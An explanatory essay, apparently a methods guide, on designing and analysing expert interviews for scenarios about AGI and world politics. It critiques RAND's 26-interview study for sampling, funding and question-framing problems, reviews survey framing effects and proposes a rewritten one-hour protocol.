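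The best defence of interviews is that they are good at finding factors, but this defence is also weaker when some specialists accept invitations less often than others. If 10 percent of specialists would mention a factor, the chance that 26 independent interviewees all miss it is only about 6 percent. But if that 10 percent accept invitations a quarter as often as everyone else, they make up 2.7 percent of interviewees, and the chance that nobody mentions the factor rises to 49 percent.

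A reader who knows how many people were invited can at least work out how much the missing people could change a result. For example, 16 of 26 interviewees might hold a view. If the researchers invited 32 people, the share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 50 to 69 percent, depending on the six who did not take part. If the researchers invited 137, roughly the number needed at the acceptance rates above, the share could be anywhere from 12 to 93 percent.

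### Who tends to be absent

Chinese officials and researchers have strong reasons to decline interviews. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The division behind RAND's 2025 study describes its work as developing options to advance the security of the United States and its allies. A Chinese engineer who talked to its staff about Beijing's plans would take a personal risk and gain nothing. Americans also face pressure over contact with Chinese experts. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" when he appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on AI regulation.

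Still, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao Qian, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks, writes that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading.

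Specialists from other countries are easier to reach, and would probably name different factors. R. David Edelman, a former American official, told Hass in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about Europe's dependence on American technology, which Europeans feared Washington might cut off. An American interviewee might well list the same dependence as a strength of the alliance, or not think of it at all.

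Staff at the leading AI companies have knowledge that would be very useful to scenario writers, but their contracts often prevent them from sharing it. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies own the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures. Interviewers often have to rely on former employees, whose knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date quickly.

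People who doubt AGI are also likely to be scarce among interviewees, since someone who considers the concept confused has little reason to spend an hour discussing its consequences. AI's progress has made it much harder to doubt that machines can do difficult intellectual work, but some sceptical arguments concern politics and economics. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the country that spread a new technology through its economy, not necessarily the one that pioneered it. If Ding is right, scenario writers should care less about who builds AGI first and more about who puts it to use. They could easily miss this if they interview nobody like him.

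### Employers and funders

Interviewees also have interests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided. Each policy would help the company that argues for it, and an interviewer who spoke to only one of them would hear a sincere and well-informed case for one side. Interests can also arise after someone has taken a position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world must beat China to AGI. Soon afterwards he launched an investment fund that is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centres.

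Funders are harder to identify than employers. Transformer traces grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to RAND, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and to a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The same foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. An interviewee, the interviewer and the journalist who writes about them could therefore all depend on the same donor. This doesn't show that the donor chose their conclusions, and Transformer's article criticizes an idea that it links to several of the foundation's other grantees. Pavel and colleagues attribute their funding to gifts from RAND supporters, whom they don't name, and income from operations.

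Asking interviewees to declare their interests is worthwhile, but it can fail because people don't always know who is funding their work. Sarma and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability for AI models. OpenAI funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's results.

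Experts with a stake in the outcome are still worth interviewing, since leaders of AI companies have recently forecast AI progress better than most outsiders. Because of that stake, though, their recommendations need more careful checking than their accounts of what they have seen.

### Are the United States and China racing to AGI?

The belief that the United States and China are racing to build AGI is very common in Washington, but many China specialists dispute it, so how a scenario treats the race can depend on who is interviewed. The belief combines three claims: companies in both countries want to build AGI, the Chinese government is trying to get there before the Americans, and whoever arrives first will gain lasting power over the other.

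There is good evidence that Chinese companies want AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans, would follow (ChinaTalk, 2025). CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that this challenged the common view that China is interested only in practical applications. By November 2026, the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

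The government's aims are less clear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's 2018 call for China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In October 2026, the Communist Party and the cabinet issued guidelines calling for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power. But in the same guidelines, they told officials to spread AI through traditional industries and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

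China specialists put most weight on this second kind of policy. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Hass that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and mostly don't treat AGI as the overriding goal. Transformer notes that the government's main AI plan never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI is really between companies, most of them American. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger of a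 race very seriously but conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. In the collection from Tsinghua, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. But the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term and treats it as separate from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the term can therefore no longer be read as meaning only general-purpose AI. That reading seems better, since planners would be unlikely to list the same thing twice. Still, the plan only promises to "explore" paths to AGI, which is weaker language than governments usually use to announce a race.

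The claim about companies is therefore well supported, but the claim about the Chinese government is much less so. A secret state programme would not appear in public documents, but one large enough to compete with American companies would need enormous numbers of scarce chips, so it would be hard to hide completely. China specialists could also be wrong. Those who said in early 2025 that China cared only about applications had to revise their view within months. Edelman agrees that talk of a race oversimplifies, but thinks racing is more "baked into" Chinese politics than American politics.

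### How the idea spread in Washington

Transformer's account begins in 2017, when China's cabinet announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions in public money, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the next year.

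After ChatGPT appeared, officials also came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the winner lasting dominance. In 2024, a congressional commission on China proposed an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of earlier Senate hearings, found that industry witnesses linked American values with lightly regulated AI and that senators then took up the link.

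The belief that Beijing is racing may still be true, even if it is useful to defence contractors. But because it is repeated so widely, agreement among specialists is weaker evidence for it. If, for example, 95 percent of Washington specialists would say Beijing was racing when it was, and 85 percent would say so when it was not, one specialist's "yes" would multiply the odds of a race by 95/85, or about 1.1. Many of these specialists also learned the idea from the same sources, so 26 such answers are much weaker evidence than 26 independent ones.

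Zilan Qian studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a trip to Washington where several people said that the United States should extend its lead over China so that it can slow down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian then checks popular reasons for thinking that China is catching up. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, which counts against the claim that Chinese scientists are going home. Another popular reason is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and electricity can't replace those.

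People in Washington would probably assume that Beijing wants AGI first, that there is a finish line, and that the contest is between states. Some researchers make the same assumptions. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, opens with the claim that the race is likely to intensify.

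The RAND team has not published how many of its 26 interviewees worked in Washington or specialized in China. Virtually all of them correctly named China as the second most advanced country in AI, but that is a judgment about its capabilities rather than its intentions. They disagreed about whether global cooperation was feasible, but the published themes include no disagreement about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Yet in one of the study's scenarios, Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling behind for good and may threaten Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires Chinese leaders to regard AGI as decisive for national power. With more China specialists in the sample, the study might have treated that belief as a critical uncertainty.

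### What Chinese scholars write

Chinese scholars would not simply have denied that there is a race. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian writes that each country sees the other as its main competitor in military AI, that neither is likely to make concessions, and that both could "win the race but lose security". Xiao objects more to the language of racing, which she thinks makes cooperation on safety politically difficult when it is most needed.

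According to Lu, the United States treats AGI as a goal to reach by concentrating resources on ever better models, while China treats it as a basic capability to build into the economy through state-coordinated computing networks, data and practical uses. The American approach may produce breakthroughs sooner but could stall if its chosen technique stops working. The Chinese approach is steadier but difficult to coordinate, and has no predictable date for a breakthrough. The axis RAND used, the number of actors who develop AGI, doesn't capture this difference.

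These authors also have interests. They work at Chinese universities and published in English, a month after the two countries' presidents had agreed to start official talks on AI, so their emphasis on cooperation suited Beijing. Researchers should take this into account, as they would when reading an Anthropic employee on export controls. Official opinion in China also keeps changing. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs, although some readers doubt that this signals a change of policy.

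### Remedies from research on elite interviewing

Political scientists have long dealt with similar problems in *elite interviewing*, the interviewing of people who hold or have held influential positions, and they disagree about how much representativeness matters. In *Getting in the Door* (2002), Kenneth Goldstein worries about what happens to a study's conclusions when the people who can't or won't talk differ from those who do. Oisín Tansey, in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007), replies in effect that it depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to reconstruct how a government made a decision needs to interview the people who made it, and a random sample might leave them out. Scenario writers who are collecting factors can likewise choose people deliberately, but Goldstein's concern applies if they write that "most experts" think something.

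A *quota* reserves places for people who would otherwise be missing. A team planning 26 interviews might keep six for Chinese specialists and six for people from neither China nor the United States. Quotas by discipline are probably less useful for forecasts, since the LEAP survey found no systematic differences between professions, but a lawyer and an engineer may notice different obstacles. Quotas can't make interviewees typical of their group, since the six Chinese specialists who agree to speak to an American think tank are likely to be unusually open to the outside world.

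Researchers can also search for dissenters. The simplest way is to end each interview by asking who would disagree most strongly, and then to invite that person. Snowball sampling tends to recruit like-minded people, but this question uses referrals to find people who disagree. It also deliberately overrepresents minority views, so researchers who use it have to give up counting how many interviewees agreed.

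*Interviewing in other languages* matters more here than in most fields, as the argument over the Chinese term for AGI shows. Researchers also need to search for interviewees in more than one language. The search terms that Pavel and colleagues list for their literature review are all in English, and a similar search for commentators would miss people who publish only in Chinese. A good interpreter can translate and also warn the interviewer that a question sounds like an accusation or a request for secrets. Where an interview would endanger the interviewee, researchers should use published writing instead, because a promise to destroy the notes offers no protection if the government is already listening.

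The easiest remedy is to report refusals. Erik Bleich and Robert Pekkanen, in *How to Report Interview Data* (2013), propose a table that lists everyone the researchers approached, how they found each person, and whether that person accepted, refused or never answered. A study that promises anonymity can instead give totals by field and country, merging any group so small that readers could guess who was in it. If RAND's study had also reported how many people it invited, readers could have judged how far to trust the word "most".

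## How the interview protocol shapes the answers

An expert's answers depend partly on the *interview protocol*, the written script that sets out the introduction, ground rules, questions and their order. Two teams could interview the same 26 people about AGI and world politics and get different lists of factors if one asked what might go wrong and the other asked what China might do. Readers can allow for this only if they can see the script. Pavel and colleagues printed theirs in full, so outsiders can criticize it, which they can't do with most interviews.

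### The parts of a protocol

In the *introduction*, the interviewer explains who is asking, for whom and about what. People need this information before they can agree to take part, but they also learn from it which answers will seem relevant. An engineer who hears that the project is about governance will probably talk about regulators, but might have talked about drones if the interviewer had mentioned the military balance.

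The confidentiality terms determine what researchers may publish and what they may keep on file. A former official may describe a cabinet quarrel only if nobody can trace the story back to them. Stronger promises of confidentiality tend to produce franker answers, but they leave readers with less information for checking those answers.

A *warm-up* question about the interviewee's work puts them at ease. It also helps the interviewer judge which later answers come from first-hand knowledge.

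*Open questions*, such as "What would decide which countries gain from AGI?", let experts answer without choosing from a list. *Prompts* are follow-ups that either ask for more detail ("Could you say more?") or introduce a new subject ("What about chips?"). Note-takers should record which kind of prompt came before an answer, because a factor that an expert raised unasked is better evidence than one they merely agreed to. In the *closing*, the interviewer asks what the questions missed and who else is worth talking to.

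In a *structured interview*, everyone gets the same questions in the same words and order. Researchers can compare and count the answers, but they learn little about anything they didn't think to ask about. In an *unstructured interview*, the interviewer brings a topic and follows the conversation. This suits the start of a project, when nobody knows the right questions. The answers can't be usefully counted, since an interviewee who never mentions export controls may not have got round to them. A *semi-structured interview* is a compromise between the two.

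The labels "structured" and "semi-structured" are loose in practice. GO-Science calls its interview method structured but tells interviewers to treat the questions as prompts for discussion. Pavel and colleagues call theirs semi-structured, but their script gives the full wording of every question and hardly any follow-ups beyond "why?", so readers can't tell how far the interviewers departed from it.

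### RAND's hour, in order

Two researchers attended each of Pavel and colleagues' interviews, one to ask questions and one to take notes. Before the first question, the interviewer explained that the project was about possible "governance scenarios" for AGI and what might make each more or less likely. Anyone who thought that factory output or chip supply would decide the outcome therefore had to depart from the governance framing to say so.

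The interviewer then told interviewees that they could skip any question or stop at any time, and that there were no right or wrong answers. The team wanted opinions based on "personal experience", which was an odd request because nobody had experienced the technology. The interviewer promised to keep answers confidential, leave names and identifying details out of any report, and destroy the notes after publication. The interviewer also asked people not to repeat what was said in ways that could identify them. That request makes more sense in a group discussion, so the team may have adapted the script from one for focus groups.

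Destroying the notes protects interviewees from leaks and hackers, but nobody, including RAND, can then check whether "many experts" meant eight people or eighteen. A less drastic option is to keep the notes and destroy only the list that links them to names, although details in the notes about a distinctive career can still identify someone.

After asking about the interviewee's background, the interviewer asked whether they saw humanity as on a path to creating AGI or as unlikely to create it in the near term. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could agree with both. The script doesn't specify how long "the near term" is, and it doesn't define AGI, although the published study does. Two people might both say humanity is on a path to AGI while one is thinking of a machine that can do any intellectual task and the other of a very good AI office assistant.

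Next, the interviewer announced four possible outcomes and presented five:

| Label | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Wins (A) | New Renaissance | Humanity keeps AGI in check, and development continues under controls, bringing an age of discovery |
| Governance Wins (B) | The Corked Bottle | People judge the risks too great and halt development |
| Governance Loses (A) | The New AI-Driven Enlightenment | AGI wins, no governance is feasible, and the role of humans is uncertain |
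| Governance Loses (B) | The SuperAGIPower | One country or alliance dominates and protects itself, leaving others out |
| Governance Loses (C) | Anarchy | Nonstate actors harness AGI in a world of weak states and fragmented societies |

Later questions also refer to "our four outcomes". In an appendix, Pavel and colleagues list three scenarios, the last with three versions, but count four in a footnote. The mismatch probably comes from a shorter draft. It would matter only if the team had added an outcome partway through the interviews, because early and late interviewees would then have chosen from different lists.

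Interviewees then said which outcome they considered most likely and which they would prefer, gave their reasons for both, and suggested other scenarios policymakers should consider. Asking about likelihood and preference separately is the protocol's best feature because it helps keep forecasts apart from wishes. But "most likely" is vague, since with five outcomes to choose from it could describe a probability of 25 percent or 95 percent.

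For the last two questions, interviewees said which outcome would be most likely in two hypothetical cases. In one, private companies lead AI development while the US government largely struggles to understand or influence it. In the other, the US government takes over, for instance by nationalizing the computing power needed to train models, much as it once controlled nuclear technology. The printed script has no closing question after these.

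Both hypothetical questions in the script concern a choice by Washington. It has no question about any foreign government, such as what would happen if Beijing nationalized its AI companies, gave away its best models or offered a treaty. Nearly all the interviewees still ranked China second in AI. This is good evidence that specialists consider China central if the interviewees brought it up themselves, but it shows very little if they were answering an improvised question about who came second.

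The study's main theme has a similar problem. Pavel and colleagues report that interviewees regularly named the centralization of AGI development as critical to the outcome. But the hour-long interview asked them to compare a world in which one country dominates with one in which nonstate actors have AGI, and private development with a government takeover. Both comparisons are about how many actors control the technology. Many interviewees may well have thought centralization was important before they arrived, but the questions would have led almost anyone to discuss it.

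### Should interviewers show drafts?

Showing experts draft scenarios can draw out more specific answers. An expert asked about AGI in general may reply that governance will be crucial, which is hard to use. The same expert, reading about nonstate actors with AGI, might object that no such group could afford the chips. Drafts also make answers comparable, because everyone reacts to the same text, and they save time with busy people. Pavel and colleagues had to show their drafts at some point anyway, because they wanted to test them.

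A list discourages people from thinking of things that aren't on it. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their choice. Some voters heard a list of five issues and others answered in their own words. Of those who heard the list, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent of the others. Only 8 percent of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43 percent of those who answered freely. RAND's interviewers asked for other scenarios only after supplying such a list.

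Rethink Priorities, a research organization, similarly notes that people in surveys of public attitudes to risk can't name a threat they have never heard of unless they are given a list. In a survey it cites, only about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people mentioned AI when they could write in threats themselves. Open answers took too much time and money for Rethink Priorities to include the question in its own large survey, but they would add little time or expense to 26 interviews.

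Drafts can also cause *anchoring*, where people start from a number or an example they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it. An interviewee who has read about a "neomedieval" world may imagine milder versions of it, even though they would have started with something quite different on their own.

The LEAP survey drew this objection in 2025. Its question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress did not let panelists answer "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that this was too much progress for the lowest option and could have anchored respondents. One of the survey's designers replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less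 could still choose "slow", and that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. Neither side could show how large the anchoring effect was, because measuring it requires giving different versions of the question to different people, and all the panelists saw the same one.

The labels in RAND's script are a more obvious mistake. "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses" show the interviewee which outcomes the researchers hope for. They also confuse whether governance works with whether the result is good. Some interviewees wanted the United States to seek permanent leadership in AI with a group of trusted partners, which closely resembles The SuperAGIPower, a scenario the interviewer had just presented as a defeat. The Corked Bottle counts as a victory, although someone who expects AGI to cure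 diseases might consider a halt a disaster. A confident former official will argue with a label like this, but a more polite interviewee may choose New Renaissance because it is hard to dislike. The labels probably distorted the answers about preferences most.

### Letting the interviewee go first

The oil company Shell pioneered a different approach, called Seven Questions, in its own scenario planning. In GO-Science's version, which also takes about an hour, the interviewer explains the scope of the project, invites the interviewee to talk about what is important for the future of the subject, and then covers these points:

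1. *The time-traveller.* What would you ask someone who already knew the outcome?
2. *An optimistic outcome.* If things went well, what would be the signs?
3. *A pessimistic outcome.* What could go wrong, and what would you worry about?
4. *The internal situation.* How would the organization, its culture and its resources have to change to reach the good outcome?
5. *Looking back.* How did we get here, and what can we learn from successes and failures?
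6. *Looking forward.* What has to be decided soon?
7. *The epitaph.* What more would you do if nothing constrained you?

GO-Science advises interviewers not to prompt or fill silences, because a silent interviewee is often thinking. Researchers may quote people, but only anonymously.

If an expert would ask the time-traveller whether Taiwan's chip factories survived, they have named a factor without being prompted. Another expert might ask how long the first country to build AGI kept it secret. RAND's outcomes describe who controls AGI, so they would not have led anyone directly to that question.

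Seven Questions has its own faults when the subject is AGI. Shell and GO-Science designed it for organizations, which have goals. A ministry can describe its vision of success, but an interviewer asking about success in world politics needs to specify whose success they mean. A Chinese scholar and an American general could give the same answer about "our" success and mean incompatible things. Because the interviewer doesn't prompt, someone may also spend most of the hour on a favourite topic. If cyberwarfare never comes up, researchers can't conclude that the person considers it unimportant.

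*Mental-models interviews* record what people believe about causes as well as which topics they raise. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the method to find out what ordinary people believed about hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The interviewer starts with a prompt such as "Tell me about radon", asks the person to expand on each point they mention, and only later raises subjects they left out. The researchers then draw the person's beliefs as a diagram of causes and effects and compare it with a diagram based on expert knowledge.

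In a scenario project, the interviewer studies the expert's own beliefs, which the expert can help to diagram. The interviewer might begin with "Tell me how AGI could change relations between the major powers." If an engineer replies that whoever has the most chips will reach AGI first, the interviewer draws an arrow from "chips" to "first to AGI" and asks what happens in between. The engineer adds training runs, then electricity, then permission to build power stations. After twenty minutes the diagram may have eight boxes. The interviewer can then ask which arrow the engineer trusts least, because that is a natural place for two scenarios to diverge.

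The diagrams are slow to make and hard to combine, since experts may use different terms, such as "state capacity" and "governance", for the same thing. Drawing can also make a guess look like a mechanism, because an expert who is unsure whether chips matter still has to draw the arrow or leave it out.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar technique in interviews of about an hour each with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, without explaining it, and then discussed the main forces that could raise or lower the risk. Next, they thought of events that were at least 10 percent likely by some earlier date and would change their estimate a lot. The interviewer drew the chosen events as a tree on a shared screen.

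The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the risk. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The panel was small, and the researchers compared the interview questions with questions written for a different purpose, not with questions from interviews in which people saw drafts. Still, the interviewees raised subjects that the platforms had partly neglected, with concrete harms from AI making up 20 percent of the interview questions and 7 percent of the platforms' questions.

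McCaslin and colleagues also report problems with their interviews. They often ran out of time, and some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't follow the format. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, and the researchers suspect that their technique encouraged this. An open protocol can therefore still push answers in one direction, particularly if it starts with human extinction.

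### How much wording can matter

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues measured several among AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of many questions, so differences in the answers between versions are unlikely to come from differences between the people.

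Grace and colleagues had 1,714 participants estimate when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimate the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues calculated these years by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding when the average reached 50 percent. Neither year is therefore the answer of a typical expert, though people usually quote both as medians.

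The 69-year gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. In the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the researchers discussed it as a framing effect, but in the version published in October 2025 they write that they don't know the cause. Some participants may not think of jobs as bundles of tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came at the end of a series, after participants had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may have led them to choose a later date for all jobs. That would be an *order effect*, a change in answers caused by earlier questions, but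 Grace and colleagues didn't test it separately.

Another comparison in the survey is much cleaner because both groups considered the same event, machines outperforming humans at every task. Half of the participants received fixed years and gave the probability that it would happen by then. The other half received fixed probabilities and gave the years. Counting from 2023, the 50 percent point was 34 years away (2057) for the first group and 17 years away (2040) for the second. An interviewer who asks "How likely is AGI by 2040?" may therefore hear more cautious forecasts than one who asks "When will there be an even chance of AGI?"

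Some changes of wording make little difference to the answers. When Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI systems to their description of safety research, support for such research stayed the same. Three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced medians of 5 or 10 percent. Researchers can't easily guess beforehand which changes will matter, so they have to test them.

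AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The closest thing to an update is LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI in the question. The system had to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and beat professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected them to agree in 2050. We can't tell from this whether opinion has moved since 2023, because the question leaves out physical work and the panel is different. For the older survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*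 recommends giving a range, 2048 to 2103, rather than the median year alone.

The most extreme framing effect in this field comes from a survey of the general public. Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, they asked for the risk as "1 in X" after giving examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The format and the examples changed together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from anchoring on the examples. AI Impacts knows of no other observation of this effect and doubts that it seriously undermines the experts' answers. People who have thought about a risk for years would probably change their answers less than people who haven't, but even a thousandth of that effect would change an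 estimate 750-fold.

In one of the best-known experiments on question order, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans in 1948 whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries to report the news as they saw it. About 36 percent said yes. Among people who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, which most of them favoured, about 73 percent said yes. The earlier question had made them think about fairness between the two countries. Question order might similarly affect an AI policy expert's answers about what Washington and Beijing should be allowed to do.

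A follow-up question can catch some of these effects. An expert who gives a late date for the automation of all jobs might explain that they were thinking of plumbers. But if all 26 interviewees hear the same wording, researchers can't tell from the notes whether another wording would have shifted the whole group's answers.

### A rewritten one-hour protocol

The version below is for a project that, like RAND's, wants both new factors and reactions to drafts.

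| Minutes | What the interviewer does or asks |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Introduces a study of "how advanced AI might affect relations between countries". Explains that the team will keep the notes without names, and asks for consent. |
| 4–8 | "What do you work on, and which parts of this subject have you seen at first hand?" |
| 8–24 | "If you could question someone from 2045 about AI and world politics, what would you ask first?" Then "What would lead to that?", drawing the answers as a diagram. |
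| 24–27 | "From now on, AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, whether or not anyone uses it widely." Asks whether this changes the diagram. |
| 27–34 | Asks for the probability that AGI exists by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2045. Asks half of the interviewees for the years in which they would put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 percent. Asks everyone for the probability of one event from their diagram. |
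| 34–44 | "Suppose Washington takes control of its leading AI companies. What does Beijing do?" "Suppose Beijing takes control of its own. What does Washington do?" "Which other government could change the outcome, and how?" |
| 44–56 | Shows three short drafts called A, B and C. "What is wrong with each? What would have to happen first?" Asks the interviewee to divide 100 percent among the drafts and "something else", then to say which they would prefer. |
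| 56–60 | "What should I have asked?" "Who would disagree with you most?" |

If the interview starts with open questions, everything in the first 24 minutes is the interviewee's own, apart from the topic. Researchers can mark the factors raised in that time as unprompted in their notes. However, this leaves RAND's interviewers about a quarter of an hour less for their drafts and makes answers harder to compare. Some people will ramble. The interviewer can ask them to pick the most important box in the diagram, but shouldn't suggest one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend "How would you describe this?" over "Would you describe this as a race?", because the second wording suggests a word to the interviewee.

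*Fixing the definition* of AGI makes it possible to compare the dates people give. The definition comes after the open questions so that people who think AGI is a confused idea can first explain what they expect from AI without relying on it. But their opening answers may then be about different technologies, so the interviewer has to ask what each person has in mind. A short definition will also leave borderline cases. LEAP's definition covers more of them, but it takes much longer to read aloud and would lead to an argument about the 90th percentile.

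The protocol asks for probabilities because the phrase "most likely" can hide a large disagreement. Many people dislike giving probabilities, and a number can make a vague hunch look exact. McCaslin and colleagues suggest telling reluctant interviewees that a rough figure will do and that nobody will hold them to it. They asked for a number at the start. Here the request follows the open questions, because a person who has just said "5 percent" may spend the next quarter of an hour defending it. The discussion may change the number, though. Two formats with 13 people each are too few interviews to measure a framing effect reliably, but using both prevents one format from biasing every answer. For researchers who mainly want probabilities, a formal elicitation procedure is a better choice than an interview.

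*Including other governments' choices* lets the what-if questions cover how governments respond to one another. A takeover in Washington might frighten Beijing into doing the same, and a scenario writer needs to know whether experts expect that. Given Hyman and Sheatsley's result, interviewers should ask half of the interviewees about Beijing first. The main drawback is that some answers will be poor, since a machine-learning researcher's guess about the Chinese leadership may be worth very little. Researchers can use the warm-up question to judge whose answers about China to take seriously. Asking about other governments also leaves less time for what happens inside the United States, such as a government that fails to understand its own companies.

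Showing the drafts late, identified only by letters, keeps them from influencing the factors and forecasts collected earlier. However, the interviewee has only four minutes for each draft and may be tired by then, and letters are harder to remember than a name like The Corked Bottle. Sending the drafts in advance would give people more time, but the drafts could then anchor their earlier answers. Interviewees will often assign most of the 100 percent to "something else". This may disappoint the team that wrote the drafts, but it is reasonable because three short stories cover only a small part of what could happen. A team with enough money could avoid the trade-off between anchoring and reading time by interviewing some people without drafts and showing the drafts to others.

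Keeping interview notes lets the team recheck a claim or return to the same questions a year later, but it may lead some people to decline an interview, especially serving officials and people in China. The interviewer can still offer to destroy the notes for these groups, and the study should report how many people chose that.

The team should try the protocol on a few other people before using it on scarce experts. AI Impacts tested its survey by having people say aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were deciding on an answer. Trial interviews take time, and volunteers who don't know the field will miss some of the problems. McCaslin and colleagues realized only in retrospect that they should have asked how likely each event in the trees was. They also began with dates that didn't fit their experts' expectations, which made some of the interviews less useful.

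## From interview notes to a list of factors

After 26 interviews of an hour each, researchers have far more notes than they can use in a scenario. They reduce the notes by *coding* them, or labelling passages by theme to compare themes across interviews. Pavel and colleagues don't describe how they got from notes to themes, so the example below is invented.

### Coding three passages

Suppose that three interviewees talk about who will control AGI:

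| Speaker | Passage | First labels |
|---|---|---|
| Former official | "If two or three governments have it, they can make a deal. If fifty companies have it, there's nobody to negotiate with." | Number of developers; states or companies; chance of an agreement |
| Chip engineer | "Forget the models. A couple of factories make the chips, and whoever gets those chips gets there first." | Chip supply; being first |
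| China scholar | "Beijing won't sign anything that looks designed to keep it in second place." | Chance of an agreement; China's status |

The coder starts by *labelling* each passage in words close to the speaker's own. "Chip supply" is a good label for the engineer's remark. "Chokepoints in great-power competition" would add a theory the engineer may not hold.

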